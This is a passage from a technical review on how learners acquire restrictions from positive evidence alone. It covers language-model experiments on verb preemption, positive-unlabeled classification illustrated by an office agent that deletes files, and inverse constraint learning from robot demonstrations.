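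They studied "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb they made one version of the conversations without its causative uses, such as "made me laugh", and another without an equal number of its other uses, such as "I laughed". Both versions for "laugh" lost 99 uses of the verb, so they differed only in the kind of use removed. They trained a model from each of five random starting points on every version, making 60 models in total.

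Before comparing these models, Wang and colleagues checked that a model trained on the full conversations had learned the restriction. It gave errors such as "Tommy laugh Mary" a lower probability than "Tommy make Mary laugh". With verbs such as "hit" and "catch", which normally take an object, it gave the version without "make" the higher probability, so it didn't just favour sentences with "make".

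The retrained models then assigned probabilities to 100 errors for each verb, none of which occurred in the conversations. If every use of a verb counts equally against an error, which uses are missing should not matter. If competing uses count for more, the error should be more probable when those are missing. Wang and colleagues also removed the causative sentences of many verbs at once, and the table shows the results.

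| Competing sentences removed | Number removed | Probability of the error, compared with removing as many other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Those with one target verb | 15 to 1,295 | Lower for most verbs |
| Those with any of 174 intransitive verbs | 4,675 | Higher for most verbs, but not "laugh" |
| All of them | 7,452 | Generally higher, but the effect was weak |

So the models avoided the errors, but not because each verb's own causative sentences preempted them. Wang and colleagues think those sentences made the errors more likely. Verbs like "boil" occur in both "Dad boiled the water" and "Dad made the water boil", so a model may learn that the two patterns go together. Training on "made me laugh" would then make it slightly more likely to accept "laughed me".

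To test preemption, researchers looked at each point in training where the data contained a causative use of one of the verbs, and measured the model's predictions just before and just after. Preemption predicts that "Tommy make Mary laugh" should become more probable and "Tommy laugh Mary" less probable. Instead, the two probabilities usually rose or fell together.

This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. Each training step covered about 8,000 words, only a few of them in the causative sentence, so something else in the same step may have changed both predictions. The test sentences also share most of their words, so learning almost anything about "laugh" or "Mary" could affect them both. A comparison with steps that contained only other uses of "laugh" would have helped. The main result also has another possible explanation. The error may have been less probable without the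 causative sentences because the remaining "I laughed" sentences were better evidence against it, not because the causatives supported it.

The numbers for some verbs are also very small, with "smile" losing only 15 sentences out of about 5 million. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with inflected forms left in, the results changed direction for "smile" and "sneeze", the two verbs with the fewest causative uses. The evidence against preemption is therefore more convincing for the verbs as a group than for any one of them.

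The weak effect of removing causatives across many verbs may be the more useful finding. It remained for most verbs when the researchers kept sentences like "made the water boil", which could still connect the two patterns. This suggests a model can combine evidence about "smile" with evidence about "laugh" and other verbs that don't take an object, as children may have to.

### When a difference creates the effect

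Four months earlier, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 14 existing models on 120 pairings of a verb with a construction (80 dative, 20 causative and 20 locative). For each pairing they measured surprisal, which rises by one bit each time a probability halves. They subtracted the surprisal of the usual sentence, such as "She donated the paintings to the museum", from that of the unusual one, "She donated the museum the paintings".

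For LLaMA-2 7B, a model from Meta, these differences correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences on the 80 dative verbs. Across the reported models, the correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.83 and was highest for the largest model. This is good evidence that the models' preferences resemble people's. But people chose which of two sentences they preferred, and a strong preference for one doesn't show that they thought the other was ungrammatical.

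Guo and colleagues also argue that competing forms explain the preferences better than the verb's total frequency does. Their preemption score, essentially the share of a verb's uses that follow its usual pattern, predicted people's choices much better than total frequency did, with a correlation of 0.58 against 0.12 when each was adjusted for the other. This isn't surprising, because a verb scores highly when speakers nearly always choose one pattern for it, and people asked to choose between the patterns will tend to do the same. The score would be about the same whether a child had heard the usual pattern a thousand times or a million, so it doesn't measure how much competing evidence the child has had.

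To get causal evidence, Guo and colleagues further trained a small GPT-2 model on 5,000 sentences. Tripling the frequency of a verb's usual pattern increased the surprisal difference by 0.73 bits per word, while tripling the unusual pattern reduced it by only 0.29 bits. The difference hardly changed for verbs with balanced training. They see the imbalance as a sign of preemption, but acknowledge that it could arise because the usual pattern already dominated the model's original training text.

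Wang and colleagues object to the measure itself, because the difference includes the surprisal of the usual sentence, and the further training made that sentence more familiar.

| | Surprisal of "donated the museum the paintings" | Surprisal of "donated the paintings to the museum" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 12.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| After further training on the usual pattern | 11.5 | 9.0 | 2.5 |

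The difference can grow, which would count as stronger preemption, even when the error becomes more probable. Wang and colleagues found this in their own models. By this measure, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" seemed to show preemption, although the causative sentences had made errors with these verbs more probable. The difference grew because the models had become better at predicting the causative sentences themselves.

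This objection seems right. A speaker choosing between two ways of saying something may well avoid the error because the alternative has become more attractive, so the difference is still a reasonable measure of what a model would say. But it can't show that the model has learned the error is wrong. Guo and colleagues could resolve much of the disagreement by reporting how the surprisal of the errors alone changed.

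Leong and Linzen's test with an invented verb has the same problem. As the verb became more frequent in active sentences, the models generally gave higher scores to test sentences containing it. The passive drop could therefore have grown because scores rose more for active sentences than for passive ones, even if evidence against the passive did not increase. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models that have seen each verb equally often.

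Guo and colleagues also make mistakes in describing earlier research. They credit their human ratings of causative verbs to a 2015 article about how attention affects judgements of frequency and duration, not verb patterns. They also contradict themselves about whether Yao and colleagues compared their models with human judgements. These mistakes don't affect the measurements from the models, but they make the comparisons with people harder to check.

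Both teams might be partly right. LLaMA-2 and the other large models learned from far more text than a child hears, and Wang and colleagues accept that preemption could appear in larger models or with more data. Testing this would mean removing competing sentences from a much larger text and training again, which takes a lot of computing time. Leong and Linzen trained 125 models just for their changes to existing verbs, and each took two days.

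### Impossible languages

The meaning of a model's success with English verbs depends on whether it can also learn rules that human languages never seem to use, such as placing a marker exactly four words after the verb. If it learned such rules as easily as real ones, its success with English verbs would show that text can teach restrictions to a learner without humanlike limits on the grammars it considers. If it struggled with them, some of that success might come from limits built into its design.

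In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions designed to be impossible as human languages. Some versions had scrambled word order, and others had rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more readily. In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to 12 languages and found that a small GPT-2 model could largely distinguish real languages from their impossible versions. That same year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider range of languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions equally easily.

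Predictability isn't the same as learnability, which is again part of the difficulty. If the words in every sentence are shuffled at random, even a learner that knows exactly how the language works can't predict the next word well, so a poor score doesn't show a failure to learn. Alterations that follow a fixed rule make a fairer test. On present evidence, these models may have some preference for humanlike languages, but it appears weaker than whatever keeps human languages alike.

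### What models can show about children

These experiments show that a learner can acquire many of the restrictions on English verbs from text alone, without corrections or a list of verb classes supplied in advance. This refutes the claim that no learner could. But children may have a different amount of evidence, or use it differently.

Leong and Linzen trained their models on 100 million words because English-speaking children hear between 26 and 91 million by the age of 13. But their text came from web pages, and their models could go through it up to 50 times. Wang and colleagues came closer to a child's experience by using real family conversations and only three passes, but they still combined conversations from many families.

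Children also know what people are talking about. They can see that somebody made the baby laugh before they hear someone describe it. They also want to be understood, which may make them notice when a parent rewords what they said. Leong and Linzen point out that a model trained to predict words is bound to be sensitive to how often words occur, while meaning may matter much more to people.

Samara and colleagues' experiment with adults shows how much this could matter, because only the animations determined whether two forms competed. A model given just the sentences would have received identical data in both conditions, so it could not have learned the restriction in only one of them, as the adults did. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the notes in some transcripts about what was happening around the child, to see whether preemption by individual verbs appears once a model has some information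 about what the speaker meant.

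## Classifiers trained without negative examples

A language model has to divide its probability among the possible next words, so each sentence it trains on slightly lowers the probability of the alternatives. A classifier that only answers yes or no has no such constraint. If all its training examples are positive, it can get every one right by always answering yes. Designers can prevent this by limiting the rules the classifier can learn, or by giving it unlabeled examples that show what else it will have to classify.

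### The smallest rule that fits

Suppose an agent describes each file by its size and age, and assumes that its user allows it to delete files within a certain range of each. On a graph of size against age, every such rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The agent adopts the smallest rectangle that contains all the files the user has deleted. The user's rectangle also contains those files, so the agent's must lie inside it. The agent may therefore refuse some files that the user's rule permits, but it will never accept one that the rule forbids, which learning theorists call one-sided error.

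We can work out how many examples are enough for the agent by drawing a strip along each side of the user's rectangle, each holding 2.5% of the permitted files. If at least one example falls in each strip, the agent's rectangle leaves out at most 10% of the permitted files. The chance that n random examples all miss a particular strip is 0.975ⁿ, so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is no more than 4 × 0.975ⁿ. For 176 examples, this is about 4.6%. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) gives the general bound as (4/ε) ln(4/δ), where ε is the acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For 10% error at 95% confidence, the bound is 176. This is the total number of examples, including negative ones, but the argument also works for 176 positive examples alone.

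This standard of success comes from Leslie Valiant, who introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. A PAC learner must reach a low error rate with high probability, after a number of examples that doesn't depend on which rule is the target. Valiant also saw why negative examples might be a problem. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) recounts his remark that it may be reasonable to discuss what elephants are typically like, but less so to discuss what non-elephants are typically like.

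The method works for rectangles because the overlap of two rectangles is also a rectangle. In 1987 B. K. Natarajan showed that if a learner must choose a rule from a fixed class and never wrongly accept anything, the overlap of any two rules in the class must also be in the class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that for classes with this property, choosing the smallest rule that fits the examples achieves the best possible error bound, up to a constant factor.

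### Why the method fails for half-planes

A half-plane rule accepts every point on one side of a straight line. A learner with both positive and negative examples can learn such rules easily. With positive examples alone, the learner can safely accept only the points that lie in every half-plane containing the examples. These points form a polygon, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the examples. A learner that accepts only this polygon never wrongly accepts a point, but it may wrongly reject nearly all the permitted ones.

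Given 1,000 points on a circle, a straight line can cut off any one of them, so for each point there is a half-plane that contains only the other 999. Suppose the target is one of these half-planes, and half of the test cases are the excluded point, while the rest are spread evenly over the other points. After 100 positive examples, at least 900 points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell which of them is the excluded one. If it accepts all the unseen points, it will misclassify about 50% of test cases. If it rejects them all, it will misclassify roughly 45% or more. Rejecting a random selection doesn't bring the average error below 45% either. With enough points on the circle, the same problem arises for any fixed number of examples.

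Gold's learner could identify a similar class, the languages that each contain every string except one, because it could wait until all the shorter strings had appeared, but a PAC learner must succeed with a limited number of examples. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) show in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* that a class is unlearnable from positives alone exactly when there are arbitrarily large sets of points where, for each point, some rule in the class excludes it and includes all the others. This pattern is so common that Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, say almost no interesting class is learnable from positives alone.

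Natarajan conjectured that a learner restricted to the rules in its class would gain nothing from being allowed to accept a few cases wrongly. Ben-David and colleagues refute this with a counterexample. Suppose the office agent's user permits deletions only in folder 1, only in folder 2, or in both of these and exactly one other folder. An agent that has seen deletions in folders 1 and 2 would be safest accepting only those two, but no rule in the class does so. It can instead add a third folder chosen at random from 1,000 others. The chance that it wrongly accepts any particular folder is then at most 1 in 1,000, so its expected error is small.

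Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class allows this kind of hedging exactly when a learner restricted to the class's rules can learn it. For some of these classes, the learner must choose at random. But the owner of the extra folder may not be satisfied with a low expected error. An agent that could use rules outside the class would accept only the two folders it had seen.

### Drawing a boundary around the examples

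Designers seldom know a set of simple rules that is sure to contain the right one. One-class classification instead draws a boundary around the examples of a single class. A common method is the one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed around 2000. It represents examples as points in a space with many dimensions, then looks for the flat surface that is farthest from the origin while still separating most of the points from it. In the original space of sizes and ages, this surface can correspond to a curved boundary around the examples.

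The method minimises

½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

where w is the direction the surface faces, ρ is its offset from the origin, n is the number of examples, and ξᵢ is how far example i falls on the wrong side. The designer chooses ν, which limits the share of training examples left outside the boundary. If more than νn examples were outside, moving the surface slightly towards the origin would reduce the penalties by more than it cost in ρ, so the method would move it. With 1,000 examples and ν = 0.05, at most 50 end up outside.

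Lukas Ruff and colleagues proposed a neural version in 2018. Their network learns to map the training examples close to a fixed point, and the classifier rejects any case that the network maps far from it. A network could do this perfectly by mapping every input to that point, but the classifier would then accept everything. To prevent this, they restricted the network's design, for example by removing the constant terms that would let it give the same output for every input.

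With both methods, somebody must decide how tight the boundary should be. A designer can use set-aside positive examples to measure how many permitted cases the classifier rejects, but not how many forbidden cases it accepts. Suppose a classifier gives each file a score and accepts scores close to 0. Scores for permitted files are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for forbidden files have the same standard deviation, but their mean could be 4 or 1.

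| Permitted files rejected | Forbidden files accepted if their mean is 4 | Forbidden files accepted if their mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 94% |
| 5% | 2% | 83% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 60% |

If the mean is 4, rejecting 5% of permitted files looks like a good compromise. If it is 1, the classifier accepts most forbidden files even when it rejects a fifth of the permitted ones. The positive examples are the same in both cases, so the designer can't tell from them which column applies.

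### What unlabeled cases add

In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, the classifier also gets an unlabeled sample of the cases it will have to judge. In the circle example, about half of this sample would be copies of the excluded point. A learner could notice that this point is very common in the sample but never appears among the positives, which is indirect negative evidence. The unlabeled sample shows how often a case should appear among the positives if it belonged, which a child has to guess.

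In 2002 Bing Liu and colleagues analysed a simple way to use this evidence. The learner considers the rules that accept every positive example and chooses the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases. The method works if the positives are a random sample and some rule in the class of rules being considered makes no errors. The class must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can divide in every possible way. Half-planes, for example, have a VC dimension of 3. The number of positive examples required and the number of unlabeled examples required both grow roughly with the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) builds on this result.

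Lee and colleagues show that the unlabeled cases can come from a somewhat different population, as long as nothing common in the real population is too rare in the sample. For example, half the sample could come from the real population and the other half from anywhere. Liu's method can fail on such a sample because a rule may do well by rejecting irrelevant cases. Lee and colleagues instead choose rules repeatedly, each time focusing on the region where the previous rule might be wrong, and accept only the cases that every chosen rule accepts.

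### Correcting for missing labels

The easiest way to train a classifier that estimates probabilities on PU data is to treat every unlabeled case as negative. The classifier then estimates the probability that a case has a label, which is lower than the probability that it is positive.

Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to correct for this. They assumed that every positive case has the same chance c of receiving a label, whatever its features x, and that no negative case receives one. A labeled case must be positive and must also have received its label, so

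p(labeled | x) = p(positive | x) × c

and therefore

p(positive | x) = p(labeled | x) / c.

If the classifier gives a file a 0.2 chance of having a label and c is 0.25, dividing by c gives a 0.8 chance that the user permits deleting it. Without this correction, no estimate should exceed 0.25, so a classifier with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject every file. The result depends heavily on c. If c were 0.5, the chance for the same file would be only 0.4.

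Elkan and Noto estimated c by averaging the classifier's outputs for labeled positives that it hadn't trained on. This works if positive and negative cases never look alike. The features of each of those examples then make it certain to be positive, so the classifier's output for it should be c.

### Estimating errors nobody can see

Another method corrects the classifier's measured error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, present the standard formula, which Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues published in 2015. Let π be the share of all cases that are positive, and let ℓ(f(x), y) be the penalty for the classifier's output f(x) when the true label is y. The average penalty is

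R(f) = π E₊[ℓ(f(x), +1) − ℓ(f(x), −1)] + Eᵤ[ℓ(f(x), −1)]

where E₊ is an average over positive cases and Eᵤ an average over unlabeled ones. The last term treats every unlabeled case as negative. This wrongly penalises the classifier for accepting the positives among them, so the formula subtracts the penalty those positives would cause.

Suppose 30% of all files are ones the user permits deleting. A classifier accepts 90% of the known positives and 34% of the unlabeled files. The positives it accepts should make up 27% of all files (0.3 × 0.9), so the other 7% must be files it wrongly accepts. It also wrongly rejects 3% of all files, for a total error of 10%. This estimate requires no labeled examples of forbidden files, and it is correct on average if π (here 30%) is correct and both samples are random.

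This formula can give a negative estimate when a flexible neural network memorises its training data. If the network accepts every labeled positive and rejects every unlabeled file, the estimated share of wrongly accepted files is 0 − 0.3, or −30%. The true share can't be negative, but training would keep pushing the network in this direction because doing so lowers the measured error. In 2017 Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues proposed a non-negative version, which replaces a negative estimate of this share with zero. This removes the reward for going below zero, but the estimate can still be too low when it is positive.

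### The share of positives

The formula also needs π, which the data alone may not determine. Suppose every labeled positive is a .tmp file, and .tmp files make up 40% of the unlabeled sample. Then π is 40% if the user permits deleting all of them, but 20% if the user protects a random half. Both cases produce the same data, so collecting more wouldn't help.

Researchers can estimate π by assuming that positive and negative cases never look alike, or only that some recognisable group of cases is entirely positive. A weaker assumption is that the distribution of negatives is not a mixture that includes the distribution of positives. In the .tmp example, each of these assumptions would rule out the 20% possibility. But if the user does protect half of the .tmp files, the classifier will treat them all as deletable.

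Mansouri and Ben-David prove how much error this can cause. Suppose all files look identical to the classifier, and the user permits deleting either 20% or 80% of them. The labeled and unlabeled samples are the same in both cases, so the learner's choice to accept or reject must be wrong in one of them. In that case its error is 80%, while the best rule's is 20%. In general, a learner that doesn't know π can't guarantee an error below the best rule's error times the ratio of the larger share to the smaller, which is four to one here. They also give an algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

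The limit does no harm when the best rule makes no errors, since four times zero is zero. Liu's method therefore doesn't need π. For most real categories, even the best rule makes some errors, and the choice of π can change which files the classifier accepts. In the example with 10% error, someone who thought π was 20% would estimate the same classifier's error at 18%.

### When the labeled positives are a biased sample

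People don't usually choose examples at random. Suppose a user would permit deleting a file with probability 0.8, whether it is small or large, but has labeled 25% of the permitted small files and only 5% of the permitted large ones. A classifier should then estimate that a small file has a 0.2 chance of being labeled and a large one a 0.04 chance. Dividing both by 0.25, the labeling rate for permitted small files, gives 0.8 and 0.16, so the classifier would wrongly reject the large file because the user rarely labels large files.

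Mansouri and Ben-David find that some bias in which positives get labeled only increases the number of examples needed. Suppose that, for every region that matters to the choice between rules, the share of labeled positives that fall in it is at least r times the share of all positives that do. Liu's method still works if some rule in the class is perfect, but it needs roughly 1/r times as many positive examples, or about ten times as many when r = 0.1. The number of unlabeled cases it needs stays about the same.

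A classifier may need much more training data if the labeled positives can also include kinds of case that never occur in the population it will judge. Mansouri and Ben-David prove a worst-case lower bound that grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and cases with different labels are always at least 0.2 apart. For 10% error at 95% confidence, the bound is about 4,500 examples in total with 10 features and about 35 million with 20. Many practical problems will be easier.

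*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) avoids the random-labeling assumption because it could be unrealistic for robot demonstrations.

### How accurate current methods are

Researchers usually choose a classifier's settings, such as how fast it learns, by testing different versions on a validation set. Wang and colleagues point out that many studies comparing PU methods used validation sets with true labels, including negatives, even though users of PU learning by definition have no labeled negatives.

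They compared 17 algorithms on images and other data. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which they divided into a positive and a negative class. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Tuned with true labels | Tuned without negative labels | Tuned without negative labels, after correcting the unlabeled sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 82.0% | 80.2% | 85.9% |
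| Non-negative estimator | 82.4% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Dist-PU (2022) | 83.6% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| Holistic-PU (2023) | 81.8% | 50.2% | not applied |

Holistic-PU looked about as good as the other methods when researchers used true labels to choose among its versions. Without those labels, its accuracy was no better than guessing, and its other scores imply that it classified nearly every image as positive. The negative labels had apparently helped researchers avoid versions that overgeneralized.

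Wang and colleagues tune classifiers without negatives by using a "proxy accuracy", which is 2π times the share of positives accepted plus the share of unlabeled cases rejected. In the earlier example, this is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.66, or 1.20. Subtracting π gives an accuracy of 0.90, which matches the 10% error. Since π is the same for every version of a classifier, the version with the highest proxy accuracy should also be the most accurate, given enough validation data.

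Another proxy, which doesn't need π, measures how often a classifier scores a positive case above an unlabeled one. On CIFAR-10, using this proxy to tune a method called P3MIX-E produced a classifier that scored positive images above negative ones about 93% of the time. Its accuracy was still exactly 50%, because it hadn't learned where to set the cutoff and labeled every image positive.

The correction in the last column of the table addresses a different problem. The unbiased estimator assumes that researchers draw the unlabeled sample separately from the whole population. But many benchmarks start with one sample, label some of its positives and remove them, which leaves too few positives among the unlabeled cases. If half of all cases are positive and half of those are labeled, only a third of the remaining cases are positive. Without the correction, some methods became less accurate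 as researchers labeled more positives. Wang and colleagues fix this by putting the labeled positives back into the unlabeled set during training. They report that the correction consistently helps, although in their results for a different division of the CIFAR-10 images, it lowered Dist-PU's accuracy from 73.5% to 72.6%.

No method was best in every comparison, and some of the older, simpler ones did well. On the second division of CIFAR-10, no method tuned without negatives exceeded 79.5% accuracy, whichever proxy the researchers used. On one task with ImageNette, a set of larger photographs, the best reached 78.9%. The researchers selected the labeled positives at random in all these tests, so accuracy could be lower for a classifier trained on files that a user chose to delete. Accuracy also gives equal weight to wrongly deleting a file and wrongly keeping one.

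## Inferring forbidden actions from demonstrations

A classifier trained on permitted cases learns only from those cases, but an observer who also knows a demonstrator's goal can learn from the options the demonstrator passed over. If a driver in a hurry takes the longer route, they probably had a reason to avoid the shorter one. Constraint inference uses this reasoning to work out which states or actions a demonstrator treated as forbidden.

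*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes an early method for robots. The program generates paths that would have been better than the demonstrator's and treats each one as unsafe. It then searches for a set of forbidden states that rules out all of these paths but none of the demonstrated ones.

### A detour on a small grid

Suppose an expert moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right, and wants to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The expert loses one point per move.

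| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | visited | visited | visited |
| Middle | start | never entered | goal |
| Bottom | never entered | never entered | never entered |

The expert takes the top route, which takes four moves. The only quicker route takes two moves and runs through the centre. An expert who always takes the best permitted route would have used it if it were allowed, so the centre must be forbidden. The bottom route also takes four moves, so the expert had no reason to prefer it, and its absence from the demonstration doesn't show that it is forbidden.

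If the observer doesn't know the reward, the same detour has other explanations. The top middle cell might hold a prize worth three points. The route over the top would then score −1 and the straight route −2, so the expert would make the detour even if nothing were forbidden. Or the centre might be muddy, with a penalty of five extra points for crossing it. A robot should then normally avoid the centre but could cross it in an emergency. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) mentions the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, where any behaviour is optimal and the observer can't learn anything from a detour.

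Another demonstration could rule out the prize as the explanation. An expert going from the top middle cell to the bottom middle cell would walk through the centre if the prize explained the first detour, and would go round if the centre were forbidden. But the expert would also go round mud, so we can't tell from this trip whether the centre is forbidden or just carries a high penalty. Most methods avoid these ambiguities by assuming a known reward, often based on distance or time.

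### Finding the most likely constraint

Real demonstrators don't always take the best route, so Scobee and Sastry assume only that better routes are more probable. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, a path ξ that avoids C has probability

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

where R(ξ) is the path's reward and Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all paths that avoid C. On the grid, this makes the two-move path about 7.4 times as probable as any particular four-move path.

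Forbidding a cell removes some paths from Z(C), which makes each remaining path more probable. The most likely constraints are therefore those that rule out as much of the expected behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. Scobee and Sastry look for them one at a time:

1. Start with nothing forbidden, and calculate how likely a path is to use each state or action.
2. Set aside every state and action that occurs in a demonstration.
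3. Forbid whichever of the others is most likely to occur.
4. Recalculate and repeat, stopping when a further constraint would hardly improve the match between the predicted and demonstrated paths.

If trips are limited to four moves, the small grid has 12 possible paths, including some that double back. With nothing forbidden, the demonstrated path has a probability of about 5.4%. The table shows how forbidding one cell would change this.

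| Cell | Share of expected trips that use it | Probability of the demonstrated path if only this cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 89% | 50% |
| Bottom middle | 22% | 6.9% |
| Bottom left | 16% | 6.5% |
| Bottom right | 11% | 6.1% |

The algorithm therefore forbids the centre first. The top and bottom routes then have a probability of 50% each, and forbidding any bottom cell would raise the demonstrated path's probability to 100%. With the stopping threshold that Scobee and Sastry chose, the algorithm would also forbid a bottom cell, blocking that route on the evidence of a single trip.

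More trips can prevent this mistake. If the expert chooses at random between two equally good routes, the chance that ten trips all go the same way is 1 in 512. But an expert who always takes the upper route out of habit would still mislead the algorithm. Similarly, a user who happens to be clearing out temporary files can mislead an office agent about which files it may delete.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated nine-by-nine grid and found that false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. They also divided a floor into one-foot squares and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They estimated the reward from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it missed some of its squares and wrongly forbade three others. The algorithm requires every demonstration to respect the constraint, so if one volunteer had accidentally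 stepped on one of the obstacle's squares, it could not have forbidden that square.

### Forbidding whatever nobody demonstrated

If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the most likely answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrations don't contain. This is the same useless rule as "exactly these three files" in the office example.

Scobee and Sastry avoid this answer by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty on the size of the forbidden set, which the designer weighs against the improvement in fit. Suppose each forbidden cell must raise the natural logarithm of the demonstrations' probability by at least 1. After one trip over the top, forbidding the centre raises it by about 2.2 and then forbidding a bottom cell raises it by about 0.7, so the learner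 forbids only the centre. After two such trips, the bottom cell's gain doubles to about 1.4, so the learner forbids that cell too. If the expert is following a habit, a sparsity penalty like this only delays the mistake.

A list of cells also doesn't suit a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that scores each state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A second network, the policy, chooses the robot's actions. Training alternates between the two. First the policy learns to maximise reward while avoiding what the scoring network currently forbids. Then the scoring network learns to give higher scores to what the expert did and lower scores to what the policy did. If the policy finds a high-reward shortcut that the expert never takes, the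 shortcut's score falls until the policy stops using it. An extra term in the training objective favours scores close to 1, so that the network forbids no more than is necessary to explain the expert's behaviour.

In one test, a simulated vehicle earned points for driving onto certain tiles of a track. A vehicle trained only on the reward shuttled back and forth on one tile, while the expert drove round the track as intended. Other tests used a simulated cheetah and ant, which could run backwards more easily than forwards but weren't allowed past a certain point behind them. Anwar and colleagues report that their method matched the expert's performance in all the tests, but so did a variant of an existing imitation method.

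The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint learned from the ant to a different robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. With the imitation method's constraint, the new robots never entered the forbidden area, but they earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint, even though each episode ended as soon as a robot broke the rule. The imitation method must have forbidden much of what the new robots needed to do. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence that a learner has found the right constraint, since a robot that never moves would also have a violation rate of zero.

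### Demonstrations of several tasks

In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) explain why demonstrations of a single task encourage a learner to forbid states that the expert merely had no reason to visit. Designers often add some randomness to a policy during training, so it occasionally visits every state it can reach. The expert visits only a few. The learner can therefore always separate the policy from the expert better by forbidding more of the states the expert did not visit.

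Their remedy is to use experts with different goals who share the same constraints. On the small grid, an expert going from the bottom left to the bottom right would walk along the bottom row, which shows that the row is permitted. An expert going from the top middle cell to the bottom middle cell would detour around the centre, which is further evidence that the centre is forbidden. The algorithm trains a separate policy for each task but one constraint for all of them, which must permit everything any expert did.

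Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could pass through the walls, but the experts treated them as forbidden. Trained on one task, the learner inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training a separate network for each task and then combining their answers also failed, presumably because each network classified the other tasks' routes as forbidden. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the experts in reward and violations.

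Kim and colleagues' proof that a constraint can be recovered exactly requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action. The small grid has 24 possible moves between neighbouring cells, so it would need 24 experts with suitably varied goals. Each must behave optimally, and the constraint must reduce the reward each can earn. Kim and colleagues consider these requirements too demanding and prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, a learner trained on enough of them will be about as safe as the experts, on average, on new tasks from that distribution. The learner could still commit a serious violation in a rare task, and the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of task.

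Kim and colleagues also describe an approach from the same year, by David Lindner and colleagues, that doesn't require knowing the reward. It treats all behaviour outside the demonstrations as unsafe and lets the learner use only mixtures of the demonstrated paths. They object that a learner following this default-deny rule could do very badly on a new task.

### Which step broke the rule?

A path that earns more reward than the expert's probably breaks a rule somewhere, but most of its steps may be allowed. Peng and Billard therefore treat the states on such paths as unlabeled and the demonstrated states as positives, which makes this a positive-unlabeled (PU) learning problem. They also point out that where the policy and the expert visit the same states, Anwar and colleagues' method trains the scoring network to raise and lower the same scores at once, and may end up forbidding something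 the expert did.

Peng and Billard (2024) describe another fault, constraint forgetting, in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. Once the policy learns to avoid a forbidden area, it produces no more examples from there, and the network may gradually start to permit the area again. To prevent this, they store some of the states that look most clearly forbidden and keep using them in training.

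In the later version of their method, Peng and Billard keep only the paths that earn more than the demonstration from the same starting point. They mark a state as forbidden if it is farther than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state, and train a classifier on these states and the demonstrations. The result depends heavily on that distance. If it is zero, the classifier forbids nearly every state the expert didn't visit.

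They compared this method with Anwar and colleagues' on a robot arm whose user wanted it to move more slowly than its motors allowed. After 30 demonstrations, the arm broke the user's speed limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the older method. In another test, where the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, it broke the rule in 0.5% of steps, but only 48% of the space that the classifier marked as forbidden really was. The low violation rate therefore came partly from forbidding too much, which did little harm because the arm could easily go around.

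### Learning without unsafe trials

A policy has to try shortcuts to find the ones that earn more reward, and outside a simulator that could mean breaking the rule in order to learn it. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to avoid this by training a model of how the robot moves, using only the expert's demonstrations. They make small random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions and use the model to predict what would have happened. If a changed stretch would have earned more reward than the original, the learner treats the changed stretch as a violation.

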